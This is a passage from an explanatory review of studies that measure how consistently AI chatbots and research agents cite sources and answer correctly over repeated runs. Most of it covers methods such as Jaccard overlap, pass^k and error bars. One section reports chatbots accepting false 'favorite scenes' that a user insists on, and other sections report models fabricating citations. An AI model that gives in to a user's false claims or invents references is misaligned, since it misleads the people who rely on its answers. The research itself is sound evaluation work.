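| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 69.1% | −6.6 | −14.5 | −14.4 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research | 74.5% | −61.3 | −19.5 | −33.8 |
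| LangChain Open Deep Research | 76.4% | −5.5 | −6.9 | −3.6 |
| DR Tulu | 69.0% | −4.1 | −4.8 | −2.3 |

Faithfulness fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of agent, feedback type and question set. The results for format requests are the most worrying, because those requests required no change to the report's content. Faithfulness kept falling for all four agents with further rounds of content requests, up to a fourth draft.

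The exact percentages are less certain than the finding that revised reports did worse. Each web page was summarized by a small model to save money before another model judged whether the page supported the claim, and a summary can leave out the relevant sentence. But every draft was checked the same way, so this is unlikely to explain the decline.

Sonar's faithfulness fell from 74.5% to 13% for a simpler reason. After the instruction to reflect and revise, 68% of its reports had no citations. Faithfulness is undefined for these reports (0 ÷ 0), a problem that may also affect Seetha Ram's table. The size of the fall suggests that Chen and colleagues scored the reports without citations as zero. If so, the remaining 32% averaged about 41%, still far below the original score. The 13% figure does not distinguish reports with no sources from reports with bad ones.

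The revised reports from OpenAI's agent contained on average 11.2 fewer citations and 7.0 fewer supported claims. LangChain's agent made more claims after reflecting, but the number of supported claims did not increase as much.

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the revisions less destructive. In one test, a separate language model, rather than the original agent, edited the report. For content requests on OpenAI's reports, this reduced the share of previously covered points damaged by the revision from 29.6% to 10.7%. Although more of the earlier content survived, citation faithfulness fell by 30.4 points, compared with 22.2 when the original agent did the revising.

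Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, measured how many sources survive a revision. They ran three models inside LangChain's agent on 50 research tasks. After each of the first two drafts, the agent received advice on weaknesses in its research, such as relying on the wrong kinds of sources. Their metric is

citation retention = links that appear in both drafts ÷ links in the earlier draft

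In the example with A, B, C and X, retention is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, compared with a turn stability of 0.6. Retention is higher because new sources don't lower it. The faultless model that keeps three papers and adds three would get a retention of 1. But a model could also add any number of irrelevant links without affecting its score, and keeping an invented work still raises retention.

The choice between the two metrics also matters for real reports. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept 54% of its links between the second and third drafts, while its average number of citations grew from 65.5 to 75.6. For a typical report with these average values, the Jaccard similarity would be only about 0.33.

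| Model | Links kept from second draft | Previously met criteria lost | Citation criteria met, second → third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0% | 23.6% | 70.0% → 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.2% | 18.6% | 63.6% → 71.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54.0% | 9.0% | 80.2% → 83.7% |

The criteria come from lists that experts wrote for each task. The models that kept more links also lost fewer of the criteria they had already met. Sabharwal and colleagues attribute this to how each model rewrites. LangChain's agent plans, searches and writes from scratch at every turn. GPT-4.1 kept less than 2% of the five-word sequences in its second draft, so it had to find nearly everything again. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept 27% and built more on its earlier work. Three models are too few to show that keeping links prevents these losses, especially since DeepSeek also searched far more than the others.

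The last column shows that low retention isn't necessarily bad. It covers only the criteria on citations, such as whether the report relies on appropriate sources. GPT-4.1 replaced nearly three quarters of its links and met almost the same share of these criteria as before. GPT-4.1 mini replaced well over half of its links and improved by more than seven points.

Both studies also ran LangChain's agent mainly on GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to reflect and revise without telling it what was wrong. The share of citation criteria met rose from 54.0% to 58.0% in Sabharwal and colleagues' test, while citation faithfulness fell by 5.5 points in Chen and colleagues' test. The questions differed and both changes are small, so chance may explain some of the contrast. The results are also compatible, because a revised report can cite better sources even if its individual claims match those sources less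 closely.

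## How citations change when the same question is repeated

A chatbot may change its citations during a conversation because the user has asked for something new. Repeating one prompt in clean sessions removes that reason, so any difference comes from the system or from the web pages it searches. The differences can be very large. In one test, two reports from the same research agent and prompt typically shared only one or two links. But the measured difference depends heavily on what counts as the same citation.

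### Comparing every pair of runs

The Jaccard formula used for turn stability also works for two runs. With more than two runs, researchers calculate the similarity for every pair and report the median or the mean. There are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs in *n* runs, so ten runs have 45.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot the same question about night shifts and memory three times. The chatbot cites works A, B and C in the first run, A, B and D in the second, and A, E and F in the third. The first two runs share two of four distinct works, an overlap of 0.5. The third run shares one of five with each of the others, an overlap of 0.2 both times. The median overlap is 0.2 and the mean is 0.3.

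Researchers use a discovery curve to judge whether further runs would keep turning up new works, which these figures don't show. The curve plots the number of distinct works seen after *k* runs. In the example, it goes 3, 4, 6. Swapping the second and third runs would make it 3, 5, 6, so researchers average the curve over many random orders.

Two chatbots can have the same pairwise similarity but very different curves for the cumulative number of different papers cited. For example, one chatbot might pick ten papers at random from the same pool of 20 in every run. Two of its runs will typically have five papers in common out of the 15 they cite in total, a similarity of 0.33. Another chatbot might cite the same five papers in every run and add five new ones each time, which also gives 0.33. After ten runs, the first chatbot has almost certainly cited all 20 papers, and its curve is flat.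 The second has cited 55, and its curve is still rising.

### Ten reports from one research agent

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) applied both methods to Google's deep research agent. In April 2026 they sent it the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times and compared the reports in three ways. The median report had 5,292 words, named 162 distinct entities (such as countries, hacking groups and software products) and cited 79 web addresses.

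| What two reports had to share | Median Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| A named entity | 0.12 |
| A cited web address | Just over 0.01 |
| An entity together with the address cited for it | 0.0073 |

At a similarity of 0.12, two reports with 162 entities each would have about 35 in common, or about a fifth of each report's entities. This share is higher than 12% because the formula divides the number of shared entities by the number of distinct entities across both reports. For the addresses, the median similarity corresponds to only one or two shared links out of 79. At that rate, ten reports would cite about 700 different addresses.

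For the third comparison, Pykälä and Kaski paired each entity with the next citation in the text. Two reports matched only where they named the same entity and cited the same address for it. Because the addresses rarely matched, this score was bound to be low, and the most similar pair of reports reached only 0.026.

Agreement also varied by entity type. It was highest for countries and hacking groups, and close to zero for security products, attack techniques and the software under attack. After ten runs, the discovery curves for most types were still rising almost linearly. Pykälä and Kaski suggest that reports on cybersecurity draw on a short list of well-known countries and hacking groups, but a nearly endless list of products and techniques.

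The study covers one system, one prompt and one topic, and the researchers don't claim that the figures apply elsewhere. They couldn't tell whether the agent found different pages each time or found the same pages and used them differently. The low overlap in web addresses doesn't prove that the evidence changed, because two pages can report the same facts and a single paper can have several addresses.

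### What counts as the same source

Agreement between answers is much higher when citations are compared by website instead of by page. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent 200 questions on each of three consumer topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) to three AI search services on nine consecutive days. Two answers counted as sharing a source if both cited any page from the same domain, such as nationalgeographic.com. Each range below spans the three topics.

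| Service | Median Jaccard similarity | Domains per answer | Domains shared by two runs | Pairs with identical domains | Pairs with no domain in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 0.29–0.31 | 10.5–10.9 | 4.5–4.9 | 0.01–0.1% | 0.4–1.6% |
| OpenAI SearchGPT | 0.33–0.40 | 3.8–4.4 | 2.0–2.5 | 5–8% | 6–9% |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 5.1–5.3 | 3.3–3.5 | 3–5% | 1–2% |

The median source overlap is about 0.30 for Gemini, up to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity, but the medians don't show all the differences. SearchGPT has a higher median than Gemini, yet two of its answers were much more likely to have no sources in common, and also more likely to have identical sources. A user who asks SearchGPT the same question twice could get anything from the same list to a completely new one, while Gemini nearly always keeps some sources and replaces others.

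Sielinski works for IQRush, a company in the AI-visibility business, which deals with how often AI services cite a client's website. His advice to measure repeatedly may suit such a company, but it also undermines the single-run reports that he describes as standard in the industry. He also sampled one topic every ten minutes for about four hours, and the citations still varied. The share of Gemini's citations that went to runnersworld.com ranged from 5.3% to 7.7%. Few web pages would have changed so quickly, so most of the variation probably came from the services.

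Gemini's score of 0.30 can't be compared directly with the 0.01 for Google's research agent, because the products, topics, prompts and units of comparison (web address or domain) were different. The unit alone can change a score from 0 to 1, since two runs that cite different pages from the same two websites have no addresses in common but all their domains in common.

Matching by address usually shows more variation than matching by domain, although Sielinski writes that it always would. An exception occurs when both runs cite the same three pages on one website, and each adds one page from a website that the other doesn't use. The runs then share three of five addresses (0.60) but only one of three domains (0.33). Neither unit is ideal for academic references, because a paper may have a DOI, a preprint page and a PubMed entry, which a fair comparison would treat as one work.

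Repeated runs agree more when the sources come from a fixed document. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V3 read 50 Italian tax-court judgments, split each one into legal issues and list the laws and cases the judge relied on. They did this twice. Both runs used temperature zero and a fixed random seed, which is supposed to make random choices repeatable. On the issues that both runs identified, the first run listed 233 references and the second listed 259, with about 180 appearing in both.

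The study reports agreement as an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the two lists. Here that is 360 ÷ 492, or 73.2%. An F1 score *F* converts to a Jaccard similarity *J* by a simple formula:

*J* = *F* ÷ (2 − *F*)

The two runs therefore have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.58. Two tax-law experts who did the same task on 20 of the judgments agreed at an F1 of 97.1%, which equals a Jaccard similarity of 0.94.

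The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The experts listed references for issues with fixed wording, while each run of the model worded the issues itself, which can change which references are relevant. Piccioli and colleagues also compared the raw output, before their software removed references that did not appear in the judgment. Even so, the gap is striking for a task in which every correct answer is in the text. The model's agreement with the experts had an F1 of about 74%, almost the same as the agreement between its own runs. Much of the disagreement between the model and the experts may therefore be random variation.

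### A score that depends on the number of runs

*GhostCite* measures repetition across all runs at once instead of comparing pairs:

stability = 1 − (unique titles ÷ total citations)

According to the paper, a score of 1 means the model always gives the same papers and 0 means it never repeats one. But the score can't reach 1, because even if every run produces the same list, its titles still count once as unique. With *r* identical runs and no title repeated within a list, the score is 1 − 1 ÷ *r*.

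This matters because the number of runs varied. The researchers collected 120 citations for each combination of model, topic and settings, in 4 runs of 30, 6 runs of 20 or 12 runs of 10. The last column of the table shows the score for a model that keeps half of its list in every run and replaces the other half with new papers.

| Citations per run | Runs | Score if all lists are identical | Score if half of each list is always new |
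|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The model in the last column behaves the same way in every row, and its pairwise Jaccard similarity is always 0.33. Its stability score rises only because there are more runs. Dividing each score by the maximum for that number of runs would correct for this. In every row, identical lists would then score 1 and half-new lists 0.5.

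*GhostCite* reports average scores for real works ranging from 0.19 for Phi-4 to 0.58 for DeepSeek V3.1. If the three run lengths count equally, the highest possible average is about 0.83, so DeepSeek is more consistent than 0.58 suggests. Most of the models had the same mix of run lengths, so their scores are roughly comparable. UI-TARS is an exception because more than half of its responses were unreadable. If only two of four runs are readable, the maximum score falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the missing runs may partly explain its low score of 0.25.

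### Whether repetition shows that a work is real

In *GhostCite*, every model repeated real works more than fabricated ones. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.51 on real works and 0.04 on fabricated ones. This suggests a simple way to test citations without a database, by asking the same question several times and keeping only the citations that recur.

Naser tested whether repeated citations are more likely to be real by giving each model the same prompts three times. Of the citations that appeared in two or three runs, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared in only one. Agreement between different models was an even stronger sign that a citation was real.

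| Models that cited the title | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

Naser argues that a real paper leaves traces in the training data, which pull the model towards the same title each time. An invented title has no such traces, so a model is unlikely to produce the same one twice, and two models are even less likely to invent the same one independently.

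A small calculation shows why the test works and where it fails. If a work has probability *p* of appearing in any one run, its chance of appearing in at least two of three runs is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The probabilities in the second column are invented.

| Type of citation | Chance of appearing in one run | Chance of appearing at least once in three runs | Chance of appearing at least twice | Share kept by the filter |
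|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous real paper | 60% | 94% | 65% | 69% |
| Obscure real paper | 10% | 27% | 3% | 10% |
| Typical invented title | 1% | 3% | 0.03% | 1% |
| Invented title that the model favors | 40% | 78% | 35% | 45% |

The filter removes nearly all typical invented citations, but it also removes 90% of the obscure real papers that the chatbot finds. Naser reports how many of the surviving citations are real, but not how many real ones the filters discard. The discarded works are likely to be less famous ones, which a researcher may need help finding. The models already cite famous work disproportionately. Depending on the model, the median real paper they cited had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the four fields. Looking up the one-off citations in a database, instead of deleting them, would avoid making this bias worse.

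The other weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that some errors recur. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest stability score for fabricated citations in *GhostCite*, at 0.23. It fabricated about 17 of every 120 citations, so roughly four of the 17 were repeats. Errors in published papers may be one cause. *GhostCite* reports that 16 conference papers cited a machine-learning paper called AugMix under an incorrect title, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to that incorrect title. Different models trained on such papers could all learn the wrong title and repeat it in every run.

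Naser's figures may also overstate how well the filters work. The analysis compared titles as strings of text, and the verifier gave the title the most weight. If a chatbot garbles a real title slightly differently in each run, each version appears only once and may fail to match the real paper. Some of the gap between one-off and repeated citations could therefore come from differences in wording rather than from whether the works exist. The true share of real works among one-off citations is probably higher than 28.6%.

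The second possible problem is that some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of papers to choose from. Naser doesn't say whether the analysis of agreement left these prompts out. If it included them, many citations would recur simply because the models copied them from the same list.

The percentages suggest that this happened. Naser gives an overall match rate of 95.6% for titles that at least three models cited. For the rates in the table to produce that average, five or more models must have cited around 70% of those titles. That is a lot of agreement for ten models working from memory, although a core of very famous papers could also produce it.

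Agreement is weaker evidence when the models are related, because they may have learned the same mistakes. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick had a Jaccard similarity of 0.31 across all the titles they cited, above the range for most pairs, and the two GPT-5 models overlapped even more. The filter also can't detect support failures, however many models agree.

### When variation does harm

Jaccard similarity doesn't show whether a new citation is better or worse than the one it replaced. To judge that, researchers need to check whether the new source is real and relevant, and whether the new answer leaves out a work it should have kept.

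In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) chose 25 highly cited guideline papers on ear, nose and throat medicine and asked three versions each of ChatGPT and Gemini for references to guidelines on each paper's topic. They repeated the questions on three consecutive days, starting a new conversation every time. The guideline paper behind each question was the "core reference", the known target for that question.

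The chatbots gave the core reference on all three days for only one to five of the 25 topics (4% to 20%), depending on the version. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of answers, ranged from 0.01 (almost no better than chance) to 0.32.

ChatGPT-4.1 with web search performed best, giving the core reference correctly in 58.7% of its responses. If it had the same 58.7% chance on every topic, independently each day, it would give the correct reference on all three days for about 20% of the topics (0.587³). No version did so for more than 20%. With only 25 topics, this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a correct answer one day did little to predict a correct answer the next.

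This kind of variation matters more than a change of secondary sources, because a doctor who asks on the wrong day may never see the main guideline. The test may still overstate the harm, since a chatbot that cited an updated version of the guideline could be marked as missing the core reference despite giving a better answer. Correct responses also needed accurate citation details, so some of the failures cited the right paper with wrong details. The models tested are now old, and the newest were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

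Variation looks much less harmful when every available source is real and on topic. For *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. In each prompt, they showed a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and asked it to write a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, changed the years and hid the citation counts to make each paper's reputation harder to recognize.

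In repeated runs on identical prompts, GPT-5 mini produced lists of cited papers with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.52. At that level, two lists of ten share about seven papers, compared with three or four if the model had chosen at random. The other three papers changed, but all ten in each list were still real and on the subject.

Although individual lists varied, the model favored largely the same papers over many prompts. The researchers calculated how often it cited each paper when the paper was available, compared with random choice. Across the 120 papers, these preferences had a correlation of 0.973 between repeats.

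Alemohammad and colleagues found that consistent citation choices concentrate citations on a small set of papers. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The 12 most cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared in about 30 prompts and random choice would have left almost none uncited. A low Jaccard similarity between two lists does not reveal this pattern, and asking the same model again would mostly return the same frequently cited papers.

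Asking different models adds only limited variety to the citations, because the models prefer similar papers. The researchers measured how much the lists for different prompts overlapped beyond what random choice would produce. Mixing all 11 models equally removed only 28% of this excess overlap. The best mixture removed about 45%, mainly by relying on the three models with the weakest preferences. Keeping only the papers on which several models agree would probably concentrate citations further, because it selects for the models' shared preferences.

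Experts did not share these preferences. Eight researchers who knew the field chose papers for 53 of the same prompts, and their combined choices were statistically indistinguishable from random selection. Their lists overlapped with the leading models' lists about as much as expected by chance, while the models' lists overlapped with one another about twice as much. Agreement between models is therefore much better evidence that a paper exists than that it is the best one to cite.

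The comparison with experts is limited because one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, the study covers a single topic, and choosing from abstracts with false authors and dates is unlike ordinary research. The experts' choices may have looked random because most of the papers were equally suitable. In that case, both the papers a model chose often and those it rarely chose would have served a reader well, and the harm would fall mainly on the authors whose work the models repeatedly leave out.

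## Whether answers stay correct over repeats, and how many repeats are needed

A chatbot can cite different sources when asked the same question twice and still answer correctly both times, so citation overlap doesn't measure whether its answers are reliable. To measure that, researchers ask the same questions several times and mark each answer right or wrong.

### Right on average, or right every time

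Three common measures summarize the marks. Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Agreement is the share of pairs of runs that get the same result on a question. The third measure, pass^k, is the share of questions that the chatbot answers correctly in all *k* runs.

Two chatbots with the same accuracy can differ widely on the other two measures:

| Chatbot | Average accuracy | Agreement between two runs | pass^5 |
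|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every question, independently in each run | 90% | 82% | 59% |
| Always answers nine questions in ten correctly and always fails the tenth | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The 59% is 0.9⁵. Agreement counts two wrong answers as a match, so a chatbot that was always wrong would also score 100%.

A similar-looking metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. It rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can show which attempt works, but someone who asks a factual question five times usually has no such test to show which answer is right.

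Researchers often run more than *k* attempts and average over every possible set of *k* attempts. If a chatbot is right in 5 of 6 runs, there are 15 ways to pick four runs, and 5 of those leave out the wrong answer. The estimate of pass^4 for that question is therefore 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

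In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied pass^k to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The table shows the five best.

| Model | Right on one try | Same question right in four runs | All four variants right in four runs each |
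|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The last column averages 86%, but it requires 16 correct answers, and most of the drop comes from varying the question. Repeating an identical question lowers these models' scores by less than two percentage points.

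GPT-6.2 Astra's results show why. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score is much higher because it tends to fail the same questions every time. Across variants, though, its errors are close to independent. Four independent questions with a 97.5% chance each would give 90.4%, and the actual figure is 92.4%. Repeating only one wording would therefore make the model look more dependable than it is for people who phrase the question differently.

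Requiring 16 correct answers also magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points under this requirement. About 4 of those 29.4 points come from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures.

The percentages don't apply to questions with citations. The team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, the models had no search tools, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image. People working alone without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models beat them on a single try. Nobody tested whether the same people would be right four times in a row.

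### The same faults every time

High agreement between repeated answers is reassuring only if the answers are good. In *An Assessment of the Accuracy and Consistency of ChatGPT*, Knee, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini 14 questions about broken collarbones, three times each in separate sessions. Four orthopaedic surgeons and trainees graded the answers and rated 11 of the 14 questions (78.6%) consistent, meaning that the three answers had similar grades, content and recommendations.

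All 42 answers mixed correct and incorrect information. Of their 128 references, 113 were fabricated and only one was correct in every detail. The graders rated the chatbot consistent on a question about a nursing-home patient whose fracture had broken the skin, but it recommended treatment without surgery. The surgeons regard such a fracture as an absolute reason to operate.

Because every answer got the same grade, the 78.6% measures whether the content and advice stayed similar. It is also imprecise, because 14 questions give a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 92%.

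### Answers under pressure

Repeats in clean sessions also can't show whether a chatbot sticks to a correct answer when the user disagrees. A team led by the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) tested this with films and novels. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, used a procedure with three steps:

1. The chatbot writes two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels.
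2. In a separate check, it labels those statements true or false, or answers that it doesn't know.
3. A user chats with it about the work and describes the two false statements as favorite scenes.

The metric is the share of false statements that the chatbot accepts in the third step. For films, this share was 64.6% for DeepSeek Reasoner, 58.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13.3% for GPT-5 and 11.2% for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 accepted very few. Another language model judged which replies accepted the falsehood.

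Ordinary accuracy would not have predicted these results. DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok each correctly labelled about 91% of the film statements written by all five chatbots, but Grok accepted far fewer falsehoods under pressure than the other two.

In a simpler test, researchers asked 12 models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film. On average, the models confirmed that there was one in 40.9% of films, and in 53.3% after the user insisted. About 11.6% of the films actually have one. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes the rise of about 12 percentage points as a 28% increase, which is a relative figure.

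Claude Opus 4 confirmed a reference in only 9.2% of films, which is below the true share, so it probably missed some real ones. The main test doesn't penalize a chatbot for rejecting true claims, because the user only makes false ones. A chatbot that always contradicted the user would get a perfect score. A fuller test would include users who are right and count how often the chatbot accepts a valid correction.

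Dutta and colleagues also note that nobody checked most of the statements against the films, so a chatbot that changes its answer may occasionally be correcting an earlier mistake. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Hard questions and unstable answers

When a chatbot gets some answers wrong, the cause may be that some questions are too hard for it or that its answers change from run to run. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) separates the two:

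ICC = variance between questions ÷ (variance between questions + variance within questions)

Variance between questions measures how much the chatbot's success rate differs across questions, while variance within questions measures how much its results vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Of the two chatbots with 90% accuracy described earlier, the one that always fails the same questions has an ICC of 1, and the one with the same chance of success on every question has an ICC of 0.

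Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their models 64 times per question. They used two tests: FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA, whose hardest level needs long chains of steps with tools. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracy *a* and the ICC. The chance of being right in both of two runs is

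*a*² + ICC × *a*(1 − *a*)

| Test and model, with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs agree | Right in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 82% | 68% |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 88% | 57% |
| GAIA hardest level, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 82% | 35% |
| GAIA hardest level, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 91% | 2% |

On FRAMES, GPT-5 has a lower ICC than GPT-4o and its answers change more often, but it is still more likely to be right twice in a row, which most users would prefer. These results are a counterexample to the argument by Mustahsan and colleagues that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too.

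In the last row, two of GPT-4o's runs would agree 91% of the time because it is nearly always wrong, even though its ICC of 0.304 suggests very erratic answers. The ICC is a ratio, so it can be low simply because scores vary little between questions. It is useful for planning an experiment, but as a measure of reliability it should be reported with accuracy, and pass^k is easier to interpret.

The ICC also takes many runs to estimate. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, two runs per question gave an ICC of 0.428, and the estimate kept falling, to 0.304 at 64 runs. The researchers recommend 8 to 16 runs for easier questions and at least 32 for the hardest.

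### Temperature zero

Repeated runs can give different text even with the temperature set to zero, because of small rounding differences, as earlier tests of GPT-4o-mini showed. But a change in wording doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had three models try to fix 500 software bugs, each using two agent programs. They ran every combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at its usual temperature. At temperature zero, the share of bugs fixed varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, which was no smaller than at the usual temperature in any of the six combinations. These standard deviations are rough because each comes from only ten runs, so where they were larger at temperature zero, the difference may be due to chance.

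Setting the temperature to zero only delayed when two runs diverged. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the typical first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th. Two runs of another model were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first searched a single file and ended in a failed fix, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

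Setting the temperature to zero can also make a model worse. In one of the agent programs, DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of the bugs at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. These are long programming tasks, where an early difference can grow over many steps, so a short factual answer may well be more stable.

### Error bars

Since results vary, a percentage needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. In Sielinski's example of 200 SearchGPT queries about running gear, tomsguide.com received 9.5% of the citations and runnersworld.com received 6.0%. Their 95% intervals overlap, at about 5.5% to 12.5% and 4.0% to 8.0%, so the difference may be due to chance.

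These intervals come from a method called the bootstrap. A program draws a random sample from the collected data, in which the same item can be drawn more than once, and recalculates the percentage. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Calculating an interval for the difference between two shares is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. Intervals of 6.0 ± 2 and 9.5 ± 2 would also overlap, but their difference would be 3.5 ± 2.8, which excludes zero. For the two websites, the difference is roughly 3.5 ± 4 points if the shares are independent, so the data are compatible with no difference. Sielinski's conclusion therefore holds, but only narrowly. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take about 800 queries.

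### Citations come in groups

Intervals for fabrication rates are harder to calculate because citations in the same answer are not independent. A chatbot that invents one reference on an obscure topic is likely to invent others in the same list. In the orthopaedic test of ChatGPT-5, for example, errors were concentrated in some responses. Ten citations from one answer therefore provide less information about the fabrication rate than ten from separate answers.

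The standard correction divides the number of citations by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of citations per answer and *ρ* is the ICC of citations within an answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers with ten citations each, and 30% of the 2,000 citations are fabricated.

| *ρ* | Divide by | Equivalent independent citations | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (citations are independent) | 1 | 2,000 | ±2.0 points |
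| 0.2 | 2.8 | 714 | ±3.4 points |
| 1 (each list is all real or all fabricated) | 10 | 200 | ±6.4 points |

Two large studies of fabrication appear to have made opposite choices about whether to base their margins of error on the number of answers or the number of citations. *GhostCite* gives DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate as 14.23% ± 1.65 points, from 27,973 citations. If those citations were independent, the margin would be only about ±0.41 points. The experiment's design implies 1,760 prompts per model, and 97.67% of DeepSeek's answers were readable, which leaves about 1,719. With 1,719 as the sample size, the usual formula gives the published ±1.65 points. The same calculation reproduces the published margins for Claude Sonnet 4, Phi-4 and Hunyuan-A13B, so the researchers very likely used the number of answers.

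Naser's interval for the same model is 28.0% to 29.9%, from 8,471 citations. Treating every citation as independent gives an interval of almost exactly that width, which suggests that the bootstrap resampled individual citations, not whole answers. Both explanations are inferences from the published numbers.

Using the number of answers as the sample size assumes that *ρ* is 1, while using the number of citations assumes that it is 0. The true value is probably in between. If *ρ* were 0.2, DeepSeek's margin would be about ±0.8 points in *GhostCite* and ±1.4 in Naser's study, where answers averaged about seven citations. The published margins make Naser's estimate look more precise, although it comes from fewer than a third as many citations.

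The wider margin may still be too narrow for some purposes. *GhostCite* covered only 40 fields, repeating the prompts within each one, and DeepSeek's rate varied enormously between fields. The number of fields therefore matters more than the number of answers for predicting its rate in a new field. These margins also don't account for the verifier's mistakes, and moving Naser's cut-off changed the rates by far more than any of the margins.

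### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two systems each complete a test *n* times, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of *σ*. The average of *n* runs has a standard error of *σ* ÷ √*n*, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2 ÷ *n*). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For that, the true difference *δ* must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

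*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*² ≈ 16*σ*² ÷ *δ*²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical *σ* of 1.5 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points then takes 9 runs of each system, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

Those runs each covered 500 tasks, which averaged out much of the randomness. Results on a single task vary much more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Identical runs of one combination typically varied more than the six averages differed from each other. When combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimate that confirming the differences they saw would take about 39 to 113 runs of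 each agent.

For fabrication rates, the same reasoning gives a number of citations. To distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 15%, each chatbot needs about

2.8² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 902

independent citations. At ten per answer, that is about 90 answers. If *ρ* is 0.2, the number of answers rises to about 253.

It is usually better to spend those answers on new questions than on repeats. With *N* questions and *T* runs of each, the variance of the average is

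variance between questions ÷ *N* + variance within questions ÷ (*N* × *T*)

For a fixed total of *N* × *T* answers, only the first term can change, and it shrinks as *N* grows. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 answers, where the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. Asking 100 questions four times gives a standard error 68% lower than asking 10 questions 40 times. By the same formula, asking 400 questions once would lower it further. Giving both chatbots the same questions and comparing them question by question also helps, because it removes much of the variation in difficulty.

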